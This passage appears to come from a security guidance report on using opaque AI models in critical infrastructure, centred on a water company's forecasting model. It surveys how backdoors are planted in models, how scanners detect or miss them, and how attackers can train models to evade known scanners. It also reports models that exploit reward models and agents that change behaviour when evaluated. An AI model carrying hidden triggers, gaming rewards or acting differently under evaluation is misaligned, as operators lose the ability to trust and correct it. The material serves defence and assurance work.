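| Assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are hard |
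| What the tester cannot do | Find any input on which the honest and backdoored models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| What the attacker must control | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |

The result for testers without the weights uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The model answers ordinary inputs normally because they fail the check, and changes its answer only when the signature is valid. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is as hard as forging the research laboratory's signature on a file. Seeing earlier attacks wouldn't help, because each new message needs its own signature.

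Having the weights doesn't make forging a signature any easier, but a tester who had them might notice the signature check itself. The stronger result rules this out for a simpler kind of model, which gives a yes-or-no answer according to whether this score is positive:

score = w₁ × cos(a₁) + w₂ × cos(a₂) + …

Each a is a sum of the inputs, weighted by random inner weights that stay fixed during training. Training sets only the outer weights, w₁, w₂ and so on. The attacker draws the inner weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone without the key would have to solve a lattice problem, of the kind that modern encryption relies on, to tell these weights from ordinary random numbers.

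The attacker can use the data and training method the customer asked for and tamper only with the random numbers. An attestation that listed the dataset and training script would be accurate but would not expose the backdoor. To rule out this attack, it would also have to show that the random numbers came from a source the trainer did not control.

Few models in use have this simple design, and later work only partly covers more complex ones. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for pre-trained image classifiers. The proof is about distinguishing the backdoored model from a slightly randomised copy of the original, so someone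 who had the original weights could still see that they had changed.

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, the attacker could not install a trigger rule that was too hard for the defender to learn.

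This is more useful after an attack than before one, because a defender who suspects nothing has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result also covers reconstructing the trigger rule and does not show that a defender could detect a backdoor.

The 2022 theorem therefore rules out a test that could clear every possible model. It does not show that the backdoors attackers are likely to use would escape existing detectors, and most backdoors in experiments have no cryptographic protection.

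### The TrojAI results

The largest trial of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. NIST and other evaluators trained sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors without seeing the models in the final tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches:

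- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably produces suspicious behaviour. It needs much more computing power but coped better as models grew.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best AUC for trigger inversion in six of the rounds.

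| Models tested | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from a narrow test. The triggers and responses in that round were fixed strings of words, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case was close to guessing. A less reliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to use it.

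One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model then continues with the same words, almost regardless of the question. Its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 in their wider tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it caught about 77% of those based on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to the models used to develop them.

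False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models also learn misleading shortcuts. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The programme called these weaknesses "natural Trojans". An operator should still take such an alarm seriously, since an attacker may be able to exploit the shortcut as they would a planted trigger.

Unlike many of the TrojAI teams, the water company knows which base model the vendor used. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when a tester could compare a tuned model with its clean original and look for odd changes. The company could subtract the laboratory's weights from the vendor's and examine the difference for signs of a backdoor added during tuning. A backdoor already in the laboratory's weights would be in both files, so this comparison could miss it.

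### Recovering triggers from open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, including poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces examples from its poisoned training data.
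2. The scanner looks for fragments that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and gives it a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signals:

L = γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence

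The first term is low when the model largely ignores the trigger while processing the rest of the question. The second is low when the fragment makes the output unusually predictable, and the third is low when the fragment makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and a low total suggests a trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. One of the five looked nothing like the original trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

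Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for the water company's tests, the true rate could be as high as 21%. The detection rate better indicates how much a clean scan should reassure an operator. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of the fixed-phrase kind. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 of these, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. This reduction is useful, but it applies only to backdoors like those in the experiment.

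The scanner is likely to do worse when the trigger is a topic or style instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The check used simpler settings than Microsoft's scanner and omitted its later steps, but those steps can't recover a trigger that never appears in the generated text.

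Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model, and says it has tested the method only on language models. The scanner would therefore be of little use to the water company, whose forecasting model takes in numbers and has no user messages to leak.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which analyses the weights without running the model and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew how the scan worked and trained the model to evade it, and this training did not make the backdoors less effective. An operator that plans for capable attackers should therefore assume that they have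 read about published scanners.

### Looking inside a running model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict what the model is about to do. To build one, a researcher can average the numbers over inputs that contain a trigger, average them over ordinary inputs, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction. An input whose numbers lie far along that direction probably contains the trigger.

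In the TrojAI language models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. However, Reese and colleagues already knew the triggers and used them to build the probes.

Probes can sometimes work without that knowledge. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which probes built from generic pairs of contrasting texts achieved an AUC above 0.99. According to the paper, such probes may fail on a different model family or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known probe. A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it beforehand.

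A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that breaks the inspected model's internal numbers down into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature matches an idea that a person can recognise. TrojAI evaluators trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on one clean model and one backdoored model. They found features for quantities, dates and music, but could not identify one for the backdoor.

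Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, did find such features, using known triggers. Their models switched from English to French or German when triggered, and some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But turning those features off rarely stopped the models from changing language. So a feature that detects a trigger may not be the part of the model that an engineer would need to repair.

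### Retraining a model to remove a backdoor

An operator with the weights can train the model further on clean data, whether or not it has found a backdoor. But the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived this kind of training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors. Training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour even made them harder to detect.

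In theory, an attacker can make a model completely resistant to further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but whose loss gradient is zero for every weight, whatever the loss function, so training steps change nothing. The pump vendor would probably notice, because its tuning would have no effect. To avoid being noticed this way, an attacker would have to protect only the backdoor and let the rest of the model learn.

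TrojAI scored attempts at removal by combining the reduction in the attack's success with the share of normal accuracy that remained:

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ original attack success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Fidelity is the fraction of the attack's success that cleaning removes, multiplied by the fraction of the model's accuracy that it preserves. If cleaning cuts the attack's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In one round with image classifiers, a simple method that deleted suspicious weights scored 0.52, while a method that rejected suspicious inputs without changing the weights scored 0.79.

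Another method, SEAM, retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it can no longer perform its normal task and the backdoor stops working. It then restores the normal task by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues consider SEAM promising but call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that no trace of the backdoor remains.

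Retraining would also leave the water company with a file that no longer matches the vendor's signature. The company would have to vouch for the cleaned version itself, and the vendor might decline to support it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor can be impossible to detect, a defence that doesn't depend on detection is attractive. The 2022 paper suggests running the model several times on each input, with different random noise added each time, and averaging the answers. This works only if the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

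Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a method with stronger guarantees for simple relationships. Suppose the correct pump-failure score is

score = 2 × temperature + 3 × vibration

and an attacker has made the model give a false answer for the input (10, 4). The correct answer is 32. Instead of asking about (10, 4) directly, the operator splits it at random into two other inputs, such as (6, 1) and (4, 3). The model gives 15 and 17, which add up to 32. The operator repeats this with other random splits and combines the results, so that a few false answers do little harm. Because the attacker can't predict the splits, the trigger is unlikely to appear in any of them. The full method chooses the questions more carefully, so that each one looks like an ordinary input.

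The operator doesn't need the model's weights to use this method, so it could work on a hosted model. But the proofs require the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another fairly simple function. Nobody has shown that the right reply to an email is such a function. Where the relationship is that simple, an operator could probably avoid much of the problem by using a small model that its engineers can read.

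### What access to the weights and training data adds

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind exercise in 2025 that gives some idea of how much an auditor's access matters. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to adopt any behaviour it had been taught that reward models overrate, even if users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

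Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

With only one team in the restricted group, skill or luck could explain part of the difference. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the exercise also can't show how much each helped. An operator that downloads an open-weight model usually gets only the weights. A backdoor would probably be harder to find than this objective, which affected the model's answers to many ordinary questions and did not depend on a rare trigger.

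The table compares what an operator can do with a downloaded model and with a hosted one.

| Method | Operator has the weights | Operator has only a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the operator's own data | Yes, and the results still apply while the file and the conditions of use stay the same | Yes, but the supplier may change the model afterwards |
| Comparison with a clean base model | Yes, if the operator has the base model | No |
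| Search for a planted response | Yes, for language models | Only if the service reveals token probabilities |
| Microsoft's trigger scan | Yes, for language models | No |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Yes, with specialist skills | No |
| Retraining | Yes, without certainty of success | Only if the supplier offers it |
| Random splitting of inputs | Only for simple relationships | Only for simple relationships |

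A hosted model's maker is much better placed than its customers to look for a backdoor, because it has the weights and the training data. A customer could ask the maker which scans it has run, how often those scans miss known backdoors, and whether an outside team has repeated them. The answers could support the A4.b indicator on testing, but the customer would have to trust the maker or the outside team. If the service runs another company's open-weight model, the customer can download the same release and scan it, though the result applies to the service only if the supplier is running those weights.

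## Measures used when a component cannot be verified

No test can rule out a backdoor in the water company's forecasting model, so the company has to plan for badly wrong forecasts. A switch that starts the pumps when the reservoir runs low works equally well whether sabotage or an ordinary fault caused the error, whereas each method of detecting backdoors relies on assumptions about the trigger.

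### Restrictions on automated decisions

An operator can reach "achieved" on outcome B4.a, secure design, only if it restricts any "automated decision-making technologies" it uses so that they cannot take actions that would harm the systems behind its essential function. The NCSC does not define the phrase, but it would presumably cover the forecasting model, the ordinary program that turns forecasts into pumping times, and any AI agent. The amber column has no matching statement, so an operator can reach "partially achieved" without restricting its models.

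Under the description of B4.a, the exploitation of any single vulnerability should not affect the essential function. A company that lost its water supply because one bad model produced a schedule that emptied the reservoir would not fit that description, even if every computer kept working. An assessor can therefore treat the model as the single vulnerability and ask what is the worst it could do with its access, although the indicator, read literally, is about harm to networks and information systems.

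The company can reduce that access by letting the model recommend a pump schedule but not control the pumps. Staff would see the schedule on a screen and enter it themselves. A sabotaged model then can't act on its own, but this takes staff time and works only if staff can recognise a bad schedule.

If the schedule does go straight to the pumps, separate equipment can enforce hard limits. On the hot day in the earlier example, the reservoir holds 2.8 million litres at 4pm, customers use half a million litres an hour, and the low forecast keeps the pumps off. Suppose a float switch starts the pumps when the level falls to 1 million litres. The reservoir reaches that level after

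(2.8 − 1.0) ÷ 0.5 = 3.6 hours

or at about 7.35pm. If the pumps deliver 0.4 million litres an hour, the reservoir then loses only 0.1 million an hour. It still holds about 760,000 litres at 10pm, instead of running dry at 9.35pm.

The switch needs its own sensor and wiring to the pumps, because an intruder who could falsify the level readings on the company's network might otherwise disable the limit along with the model. Hard limits also cover only the outcomes an engineer thought of. The company would need a second switch to prevent overflow, and perhaps a limit on how often the pumps can start, since rapid switching can damage motors. A sabotaged model could still keep the reservoir just above 1 million litres every evening without breaking any of these limits, leaving little water for a large fire or a burst main.

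Limits on an AI agent are mostly permissions. Sotiropoulos uses the term "excessive agency" for a system that can act beyond its intended scope. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. An agent that could write only to the folders it patches could not have deleted the logs.

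Narrow permissions would also have limited the backdoored agents that tried to download and run an attacker's program in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The download would fail on a network with no route to the internet. But an agent that can delete files can still do damage without an outside connection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out running the pumps.

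### Joint principles for operational technology

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The main official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American agency CISA published with the NCSC and seven other agencies on 3 December 2025. The advice is voluntary. Under its four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, govern and test it, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

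CISA and its partners are stricter about language models than about other kinds of model. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Companies typically use predictive models, such as the pump forecaster, close to the equipment, and language models on business networks with data exported from the plant.

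The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the model and the model has no standing connection back in. This suits a model that predicts maintenance needs, because its output only has to reach a screen. But the pump schedule has to reach the pumps. The water company could let through only one kind of message, a list of 48 on-or-off values for the next two days. An ordinary program would check the format before passing the list on. An attacker who controlled the model could then send a bad schedule but not a malicious program.

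Such a design supports two statements in the green column of B4.a, one on separate security zones and one on attacks hidden in input content. To reach "achieved" on outcome B5.b, an operator must also separate its essential systems from its business systems by both physical and technical means, for example with separate equipment and user accounts. Separation protects against an intruder moving from the model to other machines, but not against a harmful schedule in the correct format.

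Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and a buyer may not know it is there. CISA and its partners tell operators to demand several things from vendors:

- a contract that obliges the vendor to describe the product's AI features;
- a bill of materials, and an account of where the models come from and where they run;
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
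- a policy on how the vendor may use the operator's data;
- the ability to switch AI features off, with the operator in control of the switch.

Buyers should also ask whether the product can run on their own premises without a constant connection to the vendor. The third item covers problems that ordinary vulnerability reporting leaves out. Vendors do not usually announce flaws such as a model forecasting too little demand on hot days, so a vendor could keep all its normal promises and never mention one.

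### Human approval and manual fallback

CISA and its partners want people involved in critical decisions, and warn that problems with AI that directly controls equipment can escalate before staff notice. A person who approves each action can stop an obviously dangerous one, but is much less likely to catch bad advice that looks sensible. The forecast of 2.4 million litres in the example is wrong by 600,000 litres but does not look odd. An employee who checked every hourly forecast would see 8,760 a year, nearly all of them good, and would have little reason to question that one.

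The employee would do better with independent evidence, such as the temperature and how much water customers used on the last hot evening. CISA and its partners similarly recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

Too many warnings can also wear staff down, so the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 10,000 pumps, 10 of which are about to fail. If it catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy pumps, it raises about 200 false alarms. Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real, and staff may start to ignore them all.

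If staff reject the model's output, they need another way to run the service. CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people, and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their incident plans. CAF outcome D1.b supports this, because "achieved" requires back-up mechanisms that an operator can readily activate, even if the service then runs at a reduced level. The NCSC also suggests manual fail-over as a test method under B5.a.

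For the water company, the fallback could be the fixed timetable it used before it bought the product. This protects against a faulty model, a supplier that goes out of business and a government order to remove the product. But staff who rarely use the timetable may forget how to operate it, or the old controls may have decayed. If nobody notices the low forecast until 8pm, the reservoir will by then hold 800,000 litres, enough for about an hour and a half. A fallback that takes three hours to start would be too late, and the company would learn this in advance only by practising.

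### Contract terms for AI suppliers

| Term | What to ask for | Threat it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | Written notice to a named contact, with enough time to test | An update that makes the model worse | The supplier may consider the change too small to mention |
| Pinned version | Access to one exact version for a fixed period | Silent replacement of the model | The customer can't easily confirm which version is running |
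| Disclosure | The underlying model, where it runs, and the categories and sources of its training data | Hidden sub-contractors and components with known faults | The vendor may not know, or may owe secrecy to others |
| Incident notice | A deadline for reporting breaches and harmful behaviour | Continued reliance on a compromised product | It covers only what the supplier discovers |
| Audit rights | Access to security practices, test results and logs | Claims without evidence | An auditor cannot read the weights |
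| Exit | Export of data in a usable format, and overlap with the replacement | Dependence on one supplier | It helps little if no replacement is ready |

Most of these terms would count as security obligations under A4.a. Incident notice also supports the amber statement in A4.b on telling operators about significant events.

Pinning needs care because many suppliers sell access under a general name, such as "latest", and can change which model that name refers to. tianpan.co's *AI Procurement Clauses Lawyers Haven't Learned to Ask For* (2026) recommends that contracts specify the exact model and version, how long the supplier must keep it available, and how much notice it must give before changing or withdrawing it. According to tianpan.co's *The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter* (2026), suppliers almost never promise to run a model indefinitely, because old models take up expensive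 computing capacity, but they will negotiate notice periods and help with moving to the replacement. An operator that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't need a contract to pin the version, but it must find and install any improvements itself.

### Whether buyers obtain these terms

The US government has tried to write such terms into its own contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a standard clause on AI systems in March 2026 and issued a revised version covering only language models in June. The March draft would have made contractors keep the old model available alongside the new one for 30 days after a major revision and 15 days after a minor one, according to the consultancy Winvale. The June draft includes 30 days' notice of planned material changes, notice within seven days of finding that a change has made the model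 worse, and notice of security incidents within 72 hours.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA narrowed the clause after industry objected. Contractors would not have to disclose model weights or trade secrets, and the clause would not apply to language models inside common commercial products such as word processors. An operator that copied the June draft would leave out some of the embedded AI that CISA and its partners want vendors to disclose.

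Contractors replied that they could not meet even the narrower terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from a trade body for companies that sell to the federal government, says that major model suppliers work on standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign compliance statements for individual customers. A contractor cannot see the training data or make the supplier give notice of a model change, and often learns of a change only if the supplier publishes release notes.

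The Coalition's members would be liable under the clause, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty. But a vendor that builds its product on another company's hosted model is in a very similar position. A customer can write a notice period into its contract with such a vendor, but the vendor can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about.

Studies of contracts also suggest standard terms favour suppliers. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, a contract-analysis company, showing that 92% of AI contracts claimed rights over customer data beyond what the service needed, compared with a market average of 63%. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* reports that 17% of AI contracts clearly committed to following all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary contracts for online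 software. TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms* reports that most AI terms do not mention audit rights. These figures cover AI suppliers in general, so they don't show what the few largest model companies accept.

Some buyers negotiate better terms. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that the law firm is seeing more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix problems, particularly where AI is part of a customer's core business. A law firm mostly sees deals that customers think are worth paying to negotiate, so this is compatible with the Coalition's account of standard terms. A few large customers probably get better contracts while most accept what the supplier offers.

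The water company has a better chance of negotiating terms with its pump vendor, for which it may be an important customer, than with a large model company. The Coalition suggests that GSA negotiate with the model companies itself and publish a list of those whose terms it accepts. A British regulator or a group of operators could do the same, which would help small operators most. An operator that still can't get notice of changes could choose a downloaded model instead, or avoid using the hosted one for decisions that affect the service.

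### Staged roll-out

CISA and its partners advise testing an AI system first on equipment set aside for testing, then on realistic copies of the working systems, and only then in production. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents start with little access and gain more as experience with them grows. For the pump scheduler, the stages might be:

1. The model makes forecasts for a year, including a summer, and nobody acts on them.
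2. Staff see the forecasts and decide on the schedule themselves.
3. The product controls one reservoir within hard limits.
4. The company adds other reservoirs, one or two at a time.

The first stages can reveal ordinary faults, such as poor forecasts on hot days or a meter that reports in the wrong units. They also provide evidence for the A4.b indicator on testing and for the amber statement in B4.b on verifying software before installation. The company should repeat a shorter version of these tests for each update, since good results from the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones.

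A roll-out is much less likely to expose a backdoor, because the trigger may not appear until later. Agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. But the later stages still limit the damage. If the company has 20 reservoirs and the new version controls one, a trigger in that week's weather data can affect only that reservoir.

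### Monitoring for changed behaviour

To be assessed as "achieved" on outcome C1.a, an operator must monitor its systems closely enough to detect abnormal behaviour. CISA and its partners apply the same idea to AI by asking operators to log a model's inputs and outputs and define safe operating bounds.

Suppose the pump model's daily forecast errors normally have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4%. An alarm for any error above 12% would catch a gross failure. If an update made every forecast 4% too low, however, only about one day in 44 would set off the alarm. The average error over 16 days is steadier, with a standard deviation of

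4% ÷ √16 = 1%

so a lasting shift of 4% would stand out clearly. This assumes that each day's error is independent. In practice a heatwave can push several days' errors in the same direction, and the company would need a longer period or a wider margin.

This kind of monitoring is suited to detecting slow drift, unannounced model changes and faulty updates. It would detect a single triggered forecast only after customers had used the water, so it can't replace the float switch. An attacker could also keep the errors within the normal range.

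Good logs also help an operator reach "achieved" on B4.b, which requires it to be able to replicate automated decisions. The water company can do this if it keeps each input, the settings and the exact weights file. Language model output is usually partly random, so the operator would also have to fix or record the random choices. If the model is hosted, the operator cannot replicate its decisions once the supplier withdraws that version.

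### A second model or a simple rule as a check

A second model can check the first, but only if the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each gives a dangerously low forecast 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each model's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty weather feed. The chance that both fail is then

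(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%, which is roughly eleven times as high. Two models tuned from the same base weights could share a backdoor, and the same trigger could then set off both. The company should therefore choose a second model with a different maker and different training data, as far as it can find out.

For AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having a second agent check each new task against policy before the first agent carries it out. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents. They also warn that agents may accept one another's false output as true, and that a compromised agent can exploit the trust between them.

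A simple rule is easier to keep independent, because an engineer can read it. The water company could compare the forecast with average use on recent evenings with similar temperatures. If those evenings averaged 3 million litres, a forecast of 2.4 million would be 20% lower, and a rule that flags any gap above 15% would catch it. The product could then plan for the higher figure until someone investigated. Pumping too much mainly wastes money, provided that the overflow switch works. Other services, such as electricity grids, have no safer direction to err in, because both too much and too little generation cause trouble.

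The rule will be least reliable in weather the company has not seen before, when an independent check would be most useful. A narrow margin will also produce false alarms, while a wide one could let a careful attacker avoid detection. If the rule forecasts nearly as well as the model, the company may not need the model. CISA and its partners advise operators to consider established technology before choosing AI.

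## Whether a system with an opaque model can meet the principle

A float switch and a fallback timetable would protect the water supply from a bad forecast, but the water company would still know little about the model that made it. Outcome A4.b is largely about what a software supplier knows and can demonstrate. The forecasting model is an opaque component, meaning that nobody can work out its behaviour by reading it, even with a complete copy. This suggests an argument that no operator can earn the top grade while it depends on such a model:

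1. An operator can reach "achieved" on A4.b only if its supplier can demonstrate a thorough understanding of the software's composition and provenance.
2. A model's behaviour depends on data and training that its supplier often does not know or does not disclose.
3. No test or inspection can rule out hidden behaviour in the model.
4. Therefore no operator whose system depends on such a model can reach "achieved".

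The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. The premise about data and training contains the word "often", so it can show only that many operators will fall short. The premise about testing applies to every large model, but it concerns behaviour, which the indicator on composition and provenance does not mention. The argument also needs the assumption that a supplier cannot thoroughly understand a model's composition unless it can say how the model will behave.

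### Composition and behaviour

The wording of A4.b gives little support to the assumption that understanding a product's composition means knowing its behaviour. The NCSC put testing in a separate indicator, which would be largely redundant if that were true. None of the 19 indicators requires proof that software has no hidden function. A supplier of ordinary software can also list every library in its product without knowing what the product would do with every possible input.

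A defender of the argument could reply that a parts list matters only because people can act on it. A company that finds Log4j on a list can look up the flaw and install a fixed version. If the water company learns that its vendor tuned the model on records from 12 towns, it still can't tell how the model will forecast a hot day. A supplier could therefore satisfy the indicator for a model and provide much less security than satisfying it implies for ordinary software.

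That is a fair criticism of the indicator, but an assessor has to grade against the framework as the NCSC wrote it. Most large programs would also fail if assessors demanded proof of behaviour. An assessor can reasonably take the word "thorough" to require more from a model's supplier than a list of names, including details of where the data came from, how people cleaned it and what each round of training changed.

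### Makers that disclose

The premise that training is undisclosed is true of many models but not all. The Allen Institute, for example, published the training data for OLMo. A vendor that built on such a model and kept good records of its own tuning could demonstrate a thorough understanding of both the model's training and the tuning.

But few makers disclose this much, and an operator often has no say in which model its vendor uses. The consultancy Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC (2026) found that organisations increasingly rely on AI components outside their direct control, which makes provenance harder to trace.

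A published record may also be wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a laboratory's training computers and produces a backdoored model that still carries valid attestations. Large training runs rarely produce the same file twice, so repeating the run would not expose the fraud, and the buyer has to trust whoever signed the record. But operators already rely on such trust for much of the evidence they accept under A4, and the indicator requires the supplier to demonstrate its understanding, not to make deception impossible.

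Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that makers who want to keep their data secret issue signed statements that each reveal one fact. For example, a laboratory could attest that it had not used a particular withdrawn dataset, without listing the datasets it did use. No common method for exchanging such statements exists yet, and Cesarano and Monperrus expect makers will need pressure from regulators or customers to provide them.

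### Assurance without certainty

The premise about testing is true of large models, and for some kinds of backdoor there is a mathematical proof that no practical test can find them. But assurance does not require certainty, and neither ETSI nor the NCSC treats the remaining risk as a reason to rule AI out. ETSI warns in its European standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls, but still sets requirements for organisations that use them. In October 2025, the NCSC and the Australian Cyber Security Centre co-issued guidance under which general supply-chain risk management still applies to AI.

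Deliberate sabotage does differ from ordinary uncertainty. An engineer who tests 1,000 float switches and finds two faulty ones can estimate how likely the next switch is to be faulty. A million good forecasts don't show how likely a model is to fail on an input that an attacker chose because testers would not try it. The operator therefore has good reason to put little weight on clean tests when planning for a capable attacker, but can still have well-founded confidence in the whole system if that confidence rests on something other than the model.

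### What a third party could verify under A2.c

Outcome A2.c, on assurance, deals with this kind of confidence. It warns against taking vendors' claims "at face value", and one of its red statements describes operators that apply assurance methods "without appreciation of their strengths and limitations". An operator would match that description if it scanned a language model for triggers and filed the clean result as proof of safety, without recording which backdoors the scan can find and how often it misses them.

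A rating of "achieved" requires that a third party can verify the operator's confidence. If the water company claimed that its forecasting model contains no backdoor, no third party could verify it. The company could instead claim that the reservoir will still hold at least 700,000 litres at 10pm on a hot day, however low the forecast. An independent engineer could verify this by feeding in a false forecast, watching the float switch start the pumps, and checking the calculation.

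An operator can therefore use an opaque model and still reach "achieved" on A2.c if it makes claims that others can check. It also has to keep checking those claims, because the NCSC requires operators to validate that security measures remain effective for as long as they are needed. A2.c has no "partially achieved" column, so an operator whose only evidence is its vendor's assurances would normally get "not achieved".

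### Whether compensating measures are enough

Even if a supplier cannot demonstrate a thorough understanding of its model, the final step of the argument may fail, because compensating measures can replace a green indicator if they meet the "relevant objective". For A4 this is objective A, under which an operator must "understand, assess and systematically manage" security risks. A float switch helps the operator manage the risk from a bad forecast but does not help it understand that risk. The water company would have a better case if it also wrote down what it does not know about the model, worked out the worst forecast the model could make, and showed that the switch would contain the damage.

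The Government Cyber Unit's *Stage 4*, guidance for independent reviewers in GovAssure, explains how reviewers assess such a claim. An organisation may select an indicator that is not literally true of it and add a comment describing its alternative controls. The reviewer accepts the indicator if the justification is reasonable and supported by evidence, and must give reasons either way. Organisations are expected to use this option sparingly. The reviewer then applies expert judgement to the outcome as a whole, and must explain any grade that departs from the usual rules. The same procedure would suit A4.b once GovAssure moves to version 4.0.

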